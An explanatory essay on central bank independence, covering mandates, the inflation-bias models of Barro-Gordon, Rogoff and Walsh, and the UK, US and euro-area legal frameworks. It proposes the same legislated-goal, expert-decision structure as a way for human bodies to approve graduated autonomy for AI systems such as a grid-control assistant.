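# Central bank independence as a model for approving AI autonomy: legislated goals, expert decisions

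## How the work is divided between legislature and central bank

Under central bank independence, elected politicians set the goal of monetary policy, and appointed experts whom they cannot easily dismiss decide how to meet it. The goal is usually price stability, which most rich countries now take to mean steady inflation of about 2% a year. The Bank of England told British MPs that almost all advanced economies had adopted some form of this arrangement by 2020, according to ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026). The same division of labour might work for deciding when an AI system may act with less human approval than before.

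### Inflation and the policy rate

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Statisticians measure it by pricing a fixed basket of things households buy. Britain's main measure is the Consumer Prices Index (CPI). If the basket cost £100 in one September and £103.50 in the next, inflation is 3.5%, which was the British figure for September 2026.

A central bank influences the prices of goods such as bread and petrol indirectly, by setting a short-term interest rate called the policy rate. In Britain this is Bank Rate, the interest rate that the Bank of England pays commercial banks on their deposits with it. A commercial bank that can earn 4% there without risk has little reason to lend to anyone else for less, so a higher policy rate soon makes mortgages and business loans more expensive. Households then spend less and firms put off investment. Weaker demand makes it harder for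 shops to raise prices and for workers to win large pay rises, so inflation falls. Cutting the rate has the opposite effect.

The first link in this chain works quickly. It can even take effect before the central bank's decision, because lenders price loans on what they expect the bank to do. In 2026, war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and traders began to expect higher interest rates. By June, Bank Rate had not changed, but two-year market rates were about 0.7 percentage points above their pre-war level and the typical two-year fixed mortgage rate was about 0.8 points higher, according to the minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026).

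Economists usually estimate that a rate change takes a year or more, and often closer to two, to have its full effect on prices. Central bank officials therefore have to act on a forecast, because if they wait for inflation to appear, they will act too late. The delay also means that a rate rise hurts people before it helps them, which is awkward for politicians who face an election in between.

### Three levels of decision

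Somebody has to decide what monetary policy is for, what number counts as success, and what the policy rate should be this month. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England committee that sets the rate, similarly describes a central bank's mandate (the goal and powers that the law gives it) in *Getting the right directions* as a structured set of choices about goals, targets and instruments. He also cites a rule he credits to the economist Jan Tinbergen, that policymakers need at least as many instruments as targets. A committee with one interest rate can therefore aim properly at only one number.

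The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer drew the standard distinction between goal independence and instrument independence in 1994, and Fischer returned to it in 1995. A central bank has goal independence if it chooses its own objective, and instrument (or operational) independence if it chooses how to reach an objective that others have set. Debelle and Fischer wanted central banks to have instrument independence but not goal independence.

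With only two categories for three levels, it is unclear where the middle level, the numerical target, belongs. Briault, Haldane and King counted it as part of the goal in *Central bank independence and accountability*, a 1996 Bank of England article. They read Fischer as saying that a central bank has goal independence even if it only determines how precisely its targets are specified. Tonny Lybek, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, separated the target from the goal in *Central Bank Autonomy, Accountability, and Governance* (2004), which set out four grades of autonomy.

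| Grade | Who settles the main goal | Who settles the target | Who sets the policy rate | Lybek's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal autonomy | The central bank, usually from several goals listed in the law | The central bank | The central bank | United States |
| Target autonomy | The law, which names one primary goal | The central bank | The central bank | Euro area |
| Instrument autonomy | The law or the government | The government or legislature, in agreement with the central bank | The central bank | New Zealand, Canada, Norway |
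| Limited or no autonomy | The government | The government | The central bank, under government influence | Centrally planned economies, some developing countries |

The top row may look odd, since the United States Congress did write goals for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. But Congress did not rank those goals, which include maximum employment and stable prices, and Lybek concludes that the Federal Reserve can choose which comes first. Briault and colleagues read the same facts the other way, saying that having to serve several objectives can be thought to dilute the Federal Reserve's goal independence. Lybek's reading is better, because officials who must weigh jobs against prices, with no ranking in the law, are choosing a goal every time they vote. The German Bundesbank of the 1990s had a similar freedom because its objectives were not very precisely specified, as Briault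 and colleagues recognise. A legislature can hand over the choice of goal unintentionally by writing too many goals or by writing one too loosely.

Lybek also weighs the drawbacks of each grade of autonomy. Goal and target autonomy raise the question of why unelected officials should decide how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. In his view, instrument autonomy removes that question because elected politicians have set the target. But it does less for credibility, because a government that can change the target next year may still be tempted to, and lenders who suspect this will charge higher interest to cover the risk. This is a form of time inconsistency, in which a promise worth making is no longer worth keeping once people have relied on it. Lybek also argues that if the main reason for delegating is that central bankers are better informed, rather than that politicians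 break promises, instrument autonomy is not enough to get the best result, because the experts' knowledge also bears on what the target should be.

### One British decision, from remit to questions

In Britain (third row of the table), Parliament made price stability the Bank's objective in the Bank of England Act 1998 and left the Treasury to set the inflation target. According to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Summary, December 2025* (2025), the Bank has operational responsibility for meeting the government's target, and its nine-member Monetary Policy Committee takes the operational decisions. In November 2026, for example, the committee raised the rate to meet the Treasury's target, under the objective Parliament had set.

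At least once in every twelve-month period beginning on 1 June, the Treasury must specify what price stability means and what the government's economic policy is. It does this in a document called the remit, and published the 2026 version on 28 October, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Treasury Publishes Bank of England’s 2026 Policy Remit* (2026). The chancellor, John Healey, kept the target at 2% CPI inflation. He wrote that the target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1% counts as a miss just as 3% does. If inflation strays more than one percentage point from 2% in either direction, he expects an open letter from the governor of the Bank of England explaining why, what the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) is doing about it and how long the return will take. Healey gave no instruction about the interest rate, and wrote that the government "respects and fully supports the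 operational independence of the MPC", as quoted in ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026). A yearly remit is unusual. According to the Bank, other countries review theirs perhaps every five years.

The committee publishes its projections every quarter. In November, the Bank raised its inflation forecast for the end of 2026 from 3.2% to 3.8%, and for the end of 2027 from 2.1% to 4.0%. It expected inflation to peak at 4.9% in the second quarter of 2027 and not to return to 2% until the last quarter of 2028. These figures come from a Brazilian news report, TNOnline's *BoE eleva projeções de inflação e crescimento do Reino Unido* (2026).

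Most of the increase came from oil and gas prices, which UK interest rates cannot bring down. The committee had to judge whether higher energy prices would spread into wages and other prices, which economists call second-round effects. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) acknowledges that there was little evidence this was happening. In July the members had thought a weak economy would limit these effects, since firms short of customers cannot easily raise prices. By November the economy had proved stronger than they expected, energy prices had risen further, and several measures of wage growth and services inflation had stopped falling. The members decided that enough inflationary pressure was coming to justify acting before it showed up in the data.

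The Bank of England's rate-setting committee voted 8–1 to raise Bank Rate by a quarter of a point, to 4%. The dissenter, Catherine Mann, wanted half a point. It was the first rise since 2023, and the same proposal had lost 3–6 at the previous meeting (Popowicz, 2026, *Bank of England makes first rate hike since 2023*). Support for a rise went from three votes to all nine between the two meetings, while the 2% target stayed the same. A year earlier, the committee had split 5–4 at two consecutive meetings, first to hold the rate at 4% and then to cut it to 3.75%. The Treasury's clear target gives members a common aim, but they still need considerable judgement to decide where to set the rate, and the legislature delegates that judgement to them.

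The meeting ended on 4 November, and the Bank published the decision and its reasons the next day. It publishes the minutes on the same timetable. Since November 2025 it has also published the views of individual members. Central Banking's *Bailey switches sides as BoE holds at 4% in 5–4 decision* reported that the first set showed disagreement over the staff's central projection. Outsiders can now see how each member voted and why, and whether a member trusted the forecast.

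Later in November the governor, Andrew Bailey, and a deputy governor, Clare Lombardelli, answered questions from the Treasury Committee, the cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Bank. LBC's *Inflation peak will be lower if energy prices stay at recent levels* reports their exchanges. Oil had fallen by around 10% since the forecast and gas by 4%, and Bailey accepted that inflation would peak lower if prices stayed there. He said a further rise would have been more likely than not if they had not fallen. Lombardelli told the MPs that the burden on households weighed heavily on the Bank's rate-setting committee, but that its responsibility was to get inflation back to 2%. The MPs could press both officials but had no power to change the rate. Since 24 September they had also been running an inquiry into whether the arrangement still suits the country after nearly thirty years.

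### How the arrangement spread

West Germany set the early example with a 1957 law that founded the Bundesbank and freed it from government instructions. New Zealand provided the modern template in 1989. Its law named price stability as the goal, the minister and governor published an agreement on the numerical target, and the governor could lose the job for missing it. Britain made the change in stages. By 1996 it already had a numerical inflation target and explained its policy unusually openly, but the Bank of England had little formal independence and the chancellor still set interest rates. In May 1997 a new government gave the Bank that one decision, and the Act followed in 1998. The European Central Bank opened the same year with a statute that resembled the Bundesbank's, giving it strong independence and relatively light duties to explain itself. Lybek observes that such reforms often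 follow a crisis, and that a new law has little credibility until a good track record supports it.

### From interest rates to AI autonomy

Like an economy under a central bank, an electricity grid has a few specialists steering it and everybody depending on it. Engineers in a control room must keep the power flowing in equal to the power customers draw at every moment. When they fail, protective equipment starts to disconnect power stations and whole districts, and a local fault can become a blackout.

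Suppose the grid's operator brings in an AI system. At first the system only makes recommendations, such as starting a reserve power station, and an engineer decides whether to give the order. After some months of good proposals, the operator might let the system act subject to veto, so that it announces each action and goes ahead unless an engineer stops it within a set time. Later, it might act on its own and report afterwards, so that the engineers learn of the order once the power station is already running.

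Each move from one of these stages to the next is an autonomy step, which permits an AI system to take a class of decisions or actions with less human approval than before. The permission covers only that class, so a system allowed to start a reserve power station is not necessarily allowed to cut off a town. The approving body, which grants, refuses or withdraws these permissions, could be the company running the grid, a regulator, a minister or an institution that does not exist yet.

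The three levels carry over to this case, at least on paper. A legislature could set the broad goal, perhaps that the power supply must be at least as reliable as it was under human control. A minister or an agency could turn that goal into a numerical target, such as a limit on the hours per year that an average customer goes without power. Experts could then decide, one step at a time, whether a particular AI system's record justifies more autonomy, and publish their votes and reasons as the Monetary Policy Committee does.

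## Why governments give up control of interest rates

A government that lets a committee set its policy rate gives up the power to make mortgages cheaper before an election. Economists usually explain this choice by arguing that the power is less useful than it seems, because households and firms know the government has it and plan accordingly. Any argument for using the same arrangement to approve AI autonomy has to start with the problem that delegation solves.

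### Promises that people have reason to doubt

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain. Suppose a government wants no houses there and announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But once a town stands on the plain, the government's best remaining choice is to protect it. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

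Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it freely. A government that decided each case on its merits would keep cancelling patents, and inventors would lose their incentive. Governments avoid this by fixing the length of a patent in advance.

This problem, called time inconsistency, can arise even when the government is neither foolish nor selfish. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's model considers the entire future and picks the best option available at each moment. But tomorrow's policymaker has no reason to consider how expectations of tomorrow's decision affect what people do today. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households that all agree on what the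 government should aim for.

### How the inflation bias arises

Workers and firms rely on the government's promise of stable prices when they agree on wages for the year. If prices then rise unexpectedly, firms earn more from each sale while wages stay the same, so they hire more people and produce more. Inflation that everyone foresaw would not raise output, because the wage contracts would already have allowed for it.

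A well-meaning government may still want that extra output. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) point out that income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work. Someone who could produce £20 worth of goods in an extra hour, but would keep only £12 of it, may go home instead. The economy's normal output is therefore below what is best for society. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that, with US government debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, one extra percentage point of unexpected inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

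The argument needs a measure of how far the economy falls short of what society wants. Economists call this the loss, and a common version is:

L = ½λ(b(π − πᵉ) − k)² + ½π²

Here π is inflation, in per cent, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. Each point of surprise inflation raises output by b, measured as a percentage of normal output. So b(π − πᵉ) is how far output rises above normal, and k is how far above normal the policymaker wants it to be. The weight λ (lambda) measures how much the policymaker minds missing the output goal compared with missing the inflation goal. Squaring the misses makes large ones count much more than small ones, and the halves simplify the algebra. In the formula, the best inflation rate is zero. For a country with a 2% target, inflation can be measured as the distance from 2% instead.

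The policymaker acts after people have signed their contracts, and so takes πᵉ as given. The loss is smallest where a little more inflation would do exactly as much harm as good:

λb(b(π − πᵉ) − k) + π = 0

But workers and firms understand the policymaker's incentives too, so they expect whatever inflation rate solves this equation. When expected and actual inflation are equal, b(π − πᵉ) is zero, which leaves:

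π = λbk

This is the inflation bias. Output is at its normal level, so the country gains nothing from the inflation. The bias grows if the policymaker cares more about output, if surprises have a stronger effect, or if the output goal is more ambitious. Barro and Gordon made similar predictions in a companion article, *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, where excessive inflation depends on the natural rate of unemployment, the rate that prevails without monetary surprises.

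Suppose λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, so that the policymaker would like output to be 4% above normal.

| What people expect | What the policymaker does | Inflation | Output relative to normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation | Keeps the promise | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Zero inflation | Breaks the promise | 1.33% | +1.33% | 2.67 |
| 2% inflation | Does what people expect | 2% | 0% | 6 |
| 2% inflation | Delivers zero anyway | 0% | −2% | 9 |

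If people believe the promise and the policymaker keeps it, the loss is 4, all of it because output is lower than the policymaker wants. Breaking the promise is tempting because a little surprise inflation raises output and does almost no harm. The loss is smallest, at about 2.67, when surprise inflation is 1.33%.

People who saw this coming would expect 1.33% inflation, but then the policymaker's best choice would be 1.78%. If they expected 1.78%, it would be 1.93%. Expectations settle only at 2%, where another surprise is no longer worth the extra inflation. The loss there is 6, so everyone is worse off than if the policymaker had been unable to break the promise.

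The last row shows why this is hard to undo. Once wage contracts allow for 2% inflation, zero inflation makes labour too expensive for firms, and output falls. A government with a bad reputation therefore has to go through a recession to keep its promise of zero inflation.

Barro and Gordon also asked whether concern for reputation could replace a formal rule. Suppose people who have been fooled expect the worst for one year and then trust the policymaker again. In the example, breaking the promise reduces the loss by 1.33 this year and adds 2 to it next year, so a policymaker who gives next year at least two-thirds of the weight of this year will keep the promise. In Barro and Gordon's own version, which has a simpler formula for the benefit of surprises, the gain and the later loss are equal before any discounting. Reputation then cannot quite support zero inflation, though it can keep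 inflation below the full bias. In either version, reputation restrains impatient policymakers less. A minister who may soon be out of office has less reason to protect next year's reputation than an official with a long fixed term.

### Rogoff's conservative central banker

If the bias comes from caring about output, one remedy is to appoint someone who cares about it less. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from a "conservative" central banker, one who puts more weight on inflation than society does. In the example, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the bias from 2 points to 0.4.

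The drawback appears when something disrupts production, such as a failed harvest or a jump in energy prices. Economists call this a supply shock and write it as ε (epsilon), the percentage it would add to output if inflation came in as expected. A bad shock is negative. The central bank sees the shock before it acts, but workers and firms signed their contracts without knowing about it. Output relative to normal is now b(π − πᵉ) + ε, and the same steps as before give:

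π = λbk − λbε/(1 + λb²)

output relative to normal = ε/(1 + λb²)

The central bank can cushion the fall in output by allowing some extra inflation. If it gives output the same weight as society does, 0.5, output absorbs 1/1.5 of the shock, or 67%. The conservative banker's weight of 0.1 raises that share to 1/1.1, or about 91%.

Suppose an energy crisis would take 3% off output. A banker who shares society's priorities lets inflation rise by one point, from 2% to 3%, and output falls by 2%. The conservative banker lets inflation rise by about 0.3 points, from 0.4% to 0.7%, and output falls by 2.7%. Inflation is lower under the conservative banker both before and after the crisis, but more people lose their jobs.

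Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. A banker who cared only about inflation would eliminate the bias entirely, but would also refuse to cushion any shock. Susanne Lohmann suggested in 1992 that the government could keep a right to overrule a conservative banker when shocks are large. *Independence and Accountability* (Briault, Haldane and King, 1996) explains that the banker in her model responds more to large shocks to avoid being overruled.

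### Walsh's contract

In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh proposed a remedy without Rogoff's drawback. The government appoints a banker who shares society's priorities, but makes the banker pay a penalty that rises in a straight line with inflation. The penalty might be a cut in salary, for instance. If it costs the banker ω (omega) for each point of inflation, the banker's choice has to satisfy:

λb(b(π − πᵉ) + ε − k) + π + ω = 0

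If the government sets ω equal to λbk, which is 2 in the example, average inflation falls to zero, because the temptation to create surprise inflation is constant and a constant penalty per point of inflation cancels it exactly. The response to shocks does not change, because each extra point of inflation carries the same penalty in a crisis as in a calm year.

The next table compares the options when shocks typically add or subtract about 2% of output (a standard deviation of 2). The average losses are calculated using society's weight of 0.5, whatever the banker's priorities.

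| Who sets policy | Average inflation | Share of a shock that output absorbs | Average loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banker with society's priorities (λ = 0.5) | 2% | 67% | 6.67 |
| A conservative banker (λ = 0.1) | 0.4% | 91% | 4.92 |
| A banker who ignores output (λ = 0) | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |
| A banker with society's priorities and Walsh's penalty | 0% | 67% | 4.67 |

With shocks of this size, the conservative banker does much better than the one who shares society's priorities, and slightly better than the one who ignores output. But if the standard deviation of shocks were above about 6.6%, the conservative banker's refusal to cushion them would do more harm than the inflation bias.

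Walsh's penalty works perfectly only if the temptation to inflate is constant and the government knows its size. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's 'Conservative' Central Banker Restored*, suppose wage-setters learn something about a shock before they sign wage contracts. The inflation bias then varies from year to year, and a conservative banker can be worth having if the banker's contract cannot remove all that variation.

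Writing such a contract is also awkward in practice. In *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, Svensson (1995) argued that an inflation target looks much easier to implement. In the simplest case, a government could get the same result as Walsh's penalty by setting the target below the inflation it wants. In the example, a banker with a target of −2% would deliver average inflation of zero. The public would have to get used to a central bank that usually misses its target, and Svensson accepts that this may hurt the bank's credibility.

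### Elections and expertise

Elections give politicians a reason to misuse interest rates beyond the inflation bias, which would exist even without elections. *Central Bank Independence* (Palley, 2019) describes a 1975 model by William Nordhaus in which voters have short memories. The government stimulates the economy before an election, wins votes from the boom, and then brings inflation back down with a recession that voters forget before the next election. Nordhaus saw that an independent central bank might stop this, but worried that an agency that ignored the public's legitimate needs could be more dangerous than a few such cycles.

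Nordhaus and the economists who followed Kydland and Prescott disagree about how easily people are fooled. Voters in Nordhaus's model are fooled every time, while people in Barro and Gordon's model anticipate the policy, which produces a steady inflation bias instead of a cycle. Real electorates are probably in between. In either case, it helps to keep the decision away from people who are about to face the voters. *Central Banking as a Political Principal-Agent Problem*, a paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, finds that close ties between central bankers and the governing party do most damage when elections are near, and that making the bankers personally independent can remove the inflation bias without weakening the response to shocks.

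Expertise is a separate reason to delegate. A central bank employs full-time forecasters and may understand the economy better than anyone outside it, but this also makes the bank harder to control. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, study a central bank with private information about the economy. A strict rule would waste that information, but complete freedom would let the bank use it as an excuse for surprise inflation. Their solution is to cap inflation by law and leave the bank free to act below the cap. The cap should be tighter when the bank is more tempted to inflate and its private information matters less.

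Politicians delegate only some of the government work that needs expertise, though. In *Bureaucrats or Politicians? Part I* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini asked which tasks suit which kind of official. In their model, results depend on an official's ability, effort and luck. Politicians work hard enough to get re-elected, while bureaucrats want their profession and possible future employers to think them able. When nobody knows how able an official is, good results are strong evidence of talent, so bureaucrats have a strong reason to work for them. But politicians then have less reason to work harder, because a little extra effort is less likely to decide an election.

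Alesina and Tabellini therefore prefer bureaucrats for technical tasks in which ability matters more than effort, and for tasks where an official's ability to do them is very uncertain. They reach no general answer for redistributive policies, because the better choice depends on how clearly society can instruct the bureaucrat. They also find that politicians will want to keep control of these policies either way.

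Setting interest rates fits the description of a technical task well, but it also redistributes money. A higher rate takes money from a family with a mortgage and gives it to a retired couple with savings. Alesina and Tabellini's argument therefore supports delegation most strongly when the instructions are clear and the redistribution is a side effect. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, later proposed his own tests for when delegation is acceptable.

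### McCallum's objection

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995), the economist Bennett McCallum argued that delegation only moves the commitment problem rather than removing it. Walsh's penalty works only if the government collects it. If people trust the contract and expect zero inflation, the government would like to surprise them with 1.33% inflation, just as it would without a central bank. It can do so by quietly telling the governor that it will waive the penalty. If people suspect this, they will expect inflation from the start. The same objection applies to a conservative banker, because the government can dismiss the banker it appointed.

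Rogoff recalls that when he was trying to publish his 1985 paper, referees called an independent central bank a superficial veil that the government could strip away whenever it liked. He answers that independence creates useful frictions and barriers to interference, which may be enough.

In the model, surprise inflation works only if it arrives before people can change their contracts. A minister who sets the rate personally can act in an afternoon, but one who first has to repeal a law or publicly dismiss a governor gives lenders and unions time to react, so much of the benefit disappears before the inflation begins. This suggests that delegation can help without making interference impossible, as long as it makes interference slow and visible enough to spoil the surprise.

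A published target helps because it makes a broken promise easier to spot. *Central Bank Independence, Accountability and Transparency*, another paper from the same research centre, treats an explicit inflation target as a commitment device in itself. It recommends putting the target into law before granting instrument independence, and describes this as the Bank of England's route.

This answers McCallum only in part, because a government can also interfere slowly and in private. It can appoint sympathetic people as vacancies arise, or let a governor know that reappointment depends on lower rates. People may not notice until they have signed their contracts. How well delegation works therefore depends heavily on the rules for appointing and dismissing central bankers.

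### Blinder's doubt about the temptation

McCallum also argued that a central bank need not give in to the temptation. If its officials can see that chasing extra output brings only inflation, they can stop chasing it. Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, took a similar view in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998). He wrote that he had never seen this temptation at the Fed. In his account, central bankers aim only for the economy's normal level of output.

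In the model, this means k is zero. The bias λbk is then also zero, whatever the values of λ and b, so a conservative banker or a contract would have no bias to correct.

But Blinder worked at a central bank that was already independent, so his experience cannot show how elected politicians would behave with the same powers. Walsh (2005) notes in his dictionary entry, *Central bank independence*, that economists have often traced unrealistic output goals to political pressure. Elected officials may want a boom before an election, or may care more about jobs now than inflation later.

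If that is right, delegation works because it gives the decision to people who do not have the unrealistic goal. In the example, a banker with k = 0 and society's weight of 0.5 delivers zero average inflation and lets output absorb only 67% of a shock. This is as good as the result under Walsh's contract, and no one has to enforce a penalty. Walsh notes that researchers have not found the less stable output that Rogoff's model implies, so this account may also describe real central bankers better than Rogoff's does. Blinder's objection therefore weakens the case for unusually strict central bankers more than the case for independent ones.

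### Palley's critique of the economics

The economist Thomas Palley rejects both the argument's logic and its assumptions about the economy. He first asks why politicians selfish enough to create surprise inflation would give up the power to do so, and why independence would be necessary if they were public-spirited enough to give it up.

This objection would be strong if the inflation bias came from selfishness, but in Barro and Gordon's model it does not. Their policymaker wants what the representative citizen wants and still ends up with too much inflation. In the example, the policymaker faces a loss of 6 with discretion and 4 with a binding commitment, and so has good reason to commit before people form their expectations. A selfish politician might do the same, since voters dislike inflation and get nothing in return for it. Palley's puzzle applies better to Nordhaus's account, in which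 the politician benefits from the boom.

Palley also warns that a conservative banker replaces one bias with another. A banker who dislikes inflation too much may let prices fall, and falling prices can do even more damage. The danger is greatest when the policy rate is near zero, because the central bank cannot cut it much further. It can then help the economy by promising higher inflation later, but people may not believe that promise from a banker known to hate inflation.

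*Conservatism and Liquidity Traps* offers a partial reply. In its model, the fear that interest rates will hit zero keeps inflation below target even in normal times, and a conservative banker makes society better off by reducing that shortfall. In the European Central Bank paper *The case for central bank independence*, Dall'Orto Mas, Vonessen and colleagues (2020) add that time inconsistency does not disappear when inflation is too low. That is true, but it does not prove that strict bankers are better. When it would help to promise higher inflation, a banker who hates inflation is more likely to break that promise.

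Palley's deeper disagreement is about unemployment. In the standard model, only surprise inflation affects output, so a country with steady 4% inflation has no more jobs than one with steady 2%. Palley argues that there is a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and that economists were wrong to abandon the idea after the 1970s. If he is right, a central bank that keeps inflation very low also keeps some people out of work.

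Most economists disagree. Dall'Orto Mas and colleagues describe a consensus that the trade-off holds only in the short run, and cite studies in which high and variable inflation reduces output over the long term. The basic argument also holds in more modern models. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, models an economy in which firms have some monopoly power and change their prices only occasionally. In this model, a central bank that cannot commit itself produces higher long-run inflation if competition weakens or if taxes and similar barriers do more to discourage work, and society is much worse off than under inflation targeting. Evidence from real economies is still needed to establish the size of any lasting trade-off.

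Palley also denies that society has a single loss to minimise. In his own model, workers want high employment and will accept some inflation to get it. Owners of firms prefer a weaker economy, because a very strong one pushes up wages and eventually reduces their profits. The two groups therefore want different inflation rates, and calling either rate optimal means taking a side. He concludes that central bank independence helps owners get the rate they prefer.

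If elected politicians set the target, the two sides can fight over the number at elections, which deals with part of this problem. But a target for average inflation does not fix λ, the weight on output. In the same energy crisis, one committee with a 2% target could let output absorb 67% of the shock and another 91%. Unless the law also specifies how much unemployment is acceptable on the way back to 2%, the central bankers decide that themselves.

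## How laws state the goal and who supplies the number

The laws that give central banks their goals are short, and Britain's is only 34 words long. None of the mandates of the United States, the euro area, Britain, New Zealand, Australia or Canada contains a numerical inflation target, so someone other than the legislature has to set it.

### The legal texts

Congress wrote the American mandate in 1977. *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* requires the Federal Reserve to keep money and credit growing in line with the economy's long-run capacity to produce, so as to promote "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". Americans call this the dual mandate, although it lists three goals. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy* explains that stable prices and plentiful jobs create the conditions for moderate interest rates, so the third goal needs no separate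 policy.

Congress had first debated more ambitious proposals. According to the Richmond Fed (2011), one of the Federal Reserve's regional banks, Senator Hubert Humphrey wanted explicit employment goals, government jobs for people if the country missed those goals, and a greater role for the president's administration in monetary policy. Congress instead turned the wording of an earlier resolution into law, without setting numerical targets or ranking the goals.

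The euro area's mandate is in an international treaty. Article 127 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes price stability the European Central Bank's "primary objective". The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, whose aims include full employment, balanced growth and a cleaner environment, as long as this doesn't compromise price stability. Article 130 forbids the bank to seek or take instructions from any government or EU body, and governments promise not to try to influence its decision-makers. Amending the treaty requires every member state's agreement, so none can change these articles alone, as Salib and Ghazaleh (2025) point out in *The Bank of England’s statutory monetary policy objectives*.

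Section 11 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* requires the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, including its objectives for growth and employment. Salib and Ghazaleh show that this wording is much closer to the European treaty, which drew on the Bundesbank's law of 1957, than to the Fed's mandate. Gordon Brown, the chancellor who gave the Bank its independence, later said he had intended its objectives to be "exactly the same as the Fed".

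Section 12 of the Act requires the Treasury to issue a remit every year, a requirement with no European counterpart. The Treasury must publish the remit and lay it before Parliament, but Parliament does not vote on it. Ministers chose the broad phrase "price stability" over an inflation target to leave room for a fixed exchange rate, which a legal inflation target might have stopped the Bank from defending.

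New Zealand has changed its goal most often. Its 1989 law named only price stability. In 2018 a Labour-led government passed a law that gave employment equal status from the following year, and in December 2023 a new government reversed that change. The central bank must now keep the general level of prices stable "over the medium term". The finance minister sets the inflation target, as in Britain, but must consult the central bank first. The central bank also advises on the remit every five years, and a minister who rejects that advice must publicly explain why.

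The table uses Salib and Ghazaleh's comparison, which also covers Australia and Canada.

| Central bank | Broad goal | Who can change the goal | Who sets and can change the number | Can the government override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, unranked | Congress | The Federal Reserve (2%) | No |
| European Central Bank | Price stability first, then the EU's general economic policies | All member states, by amending the treaty | The European Central Bank (2%) | No |
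| Bank of England | Price stability first, then the government's economic policy | Parliament | The Treasury (2%) | Yes, in extreme economic circumstances |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | Price stability | Parliament | The finance minister (1–3%, aiming near 2%) | Yes, by a formal order that sets a different objective |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Price stability and full employment, equally | Parliament | The government and the bank jointly (2–3%) | Yes |
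| Bank of Canada | The country's economic and financial welfare | Parliament | The government and the bank jointly (2%, within 1–3%) | Yes, by a published directive |

A goal is a stronger promise when it is hard to change. A European government that wanted more inflation would have to persuade every other member state to change the goal. New Zealand, by contrast, rewrote its goal twice in about five years, each time needing only a parliamentary majority. But if the euro area's goal turned out to be wrong, correcting it would be just as hard.

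### Central banks that choose their own number

The Federal Reserve had a legal duty to promote stable prices for more than thirty years before it announced what inflation rate counted as stable. Its rate-setting committee adopted a 2% target on 24 January 2012 in a short strategy document, which it most recently reaffirmed in January 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Statement on Longer Run Goals*, 2026). Congress did not vote on the figure. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress, notes that the mandate lets the central bank decide what maximum employment and stable prices mean. The committee has never set a numerical target for maximum employment.

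Salib and Ghazaleh add that no law requires the strategy document or makes it binding on the committee. Even so, Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's vice-chair, compared it to a constitution.

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve's policy committee began aiming for inflation that averages 2% over time. Suppose inflation has run at 1.5% for four years. Under an ordinary 2% target, the committee would aim for 2% from then on. Under an average target, it might aim for 2.5% for the next four years to make up the difference. Goods that cost $100 at the start would then cost about $117 after eight years, compared with $115 under the ordinary target. The higher prices would help people with fixed-rate debts and hurt people with fixed pensions. Jerome Powell, then the chair, said the committee was not tying itself to a formula for the average, so outsiders could not work out how much extra inflation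 to expect.

The committee also began to focus on "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum, which meant that a strong jobs market alone was no longer a reason to raise rates. In 2025, after the highest inflation in four decades, it dropped both the averaging and the emphasis on shortfalls. It kept the 2% inflation target, which the Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) presents as the committee's own judgement of the rate most consistent with its mandate. Congress did not change the mandate during this period.

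The European Central Bank has also redefined its target without a change to the treaty. In 1998 it defined price stability as inflation below 2%. In 2003 it said it would aim for a rate below, but close to, 2%. It never said how close, so people could reasonably disagree about whether 1.6% was a success. In 2021 it adopted a target of exactly 2% and said inflation below the target was as undesirable as inflation above it. Inflation had been too low for years, and the bank hoped a clearer target would raise it by persuading people to expect 2%.

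In Britain, the Treasury makes such changes. In 2003 it replaced a target of 2.5%, measured by a version of the older Retail Prices Index, with 2% on the Consumer Prices Index. In 1999 the Bank of England's governor told a House of Lords committee that the Monetary Policy Committee preferred the government to set the target. But Sushil Wadhwani, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, suggested in 2024 that the government should let the Bank set the target instead. He thought lenders might then trust Britain to keep inflation low and charge its government less interest.

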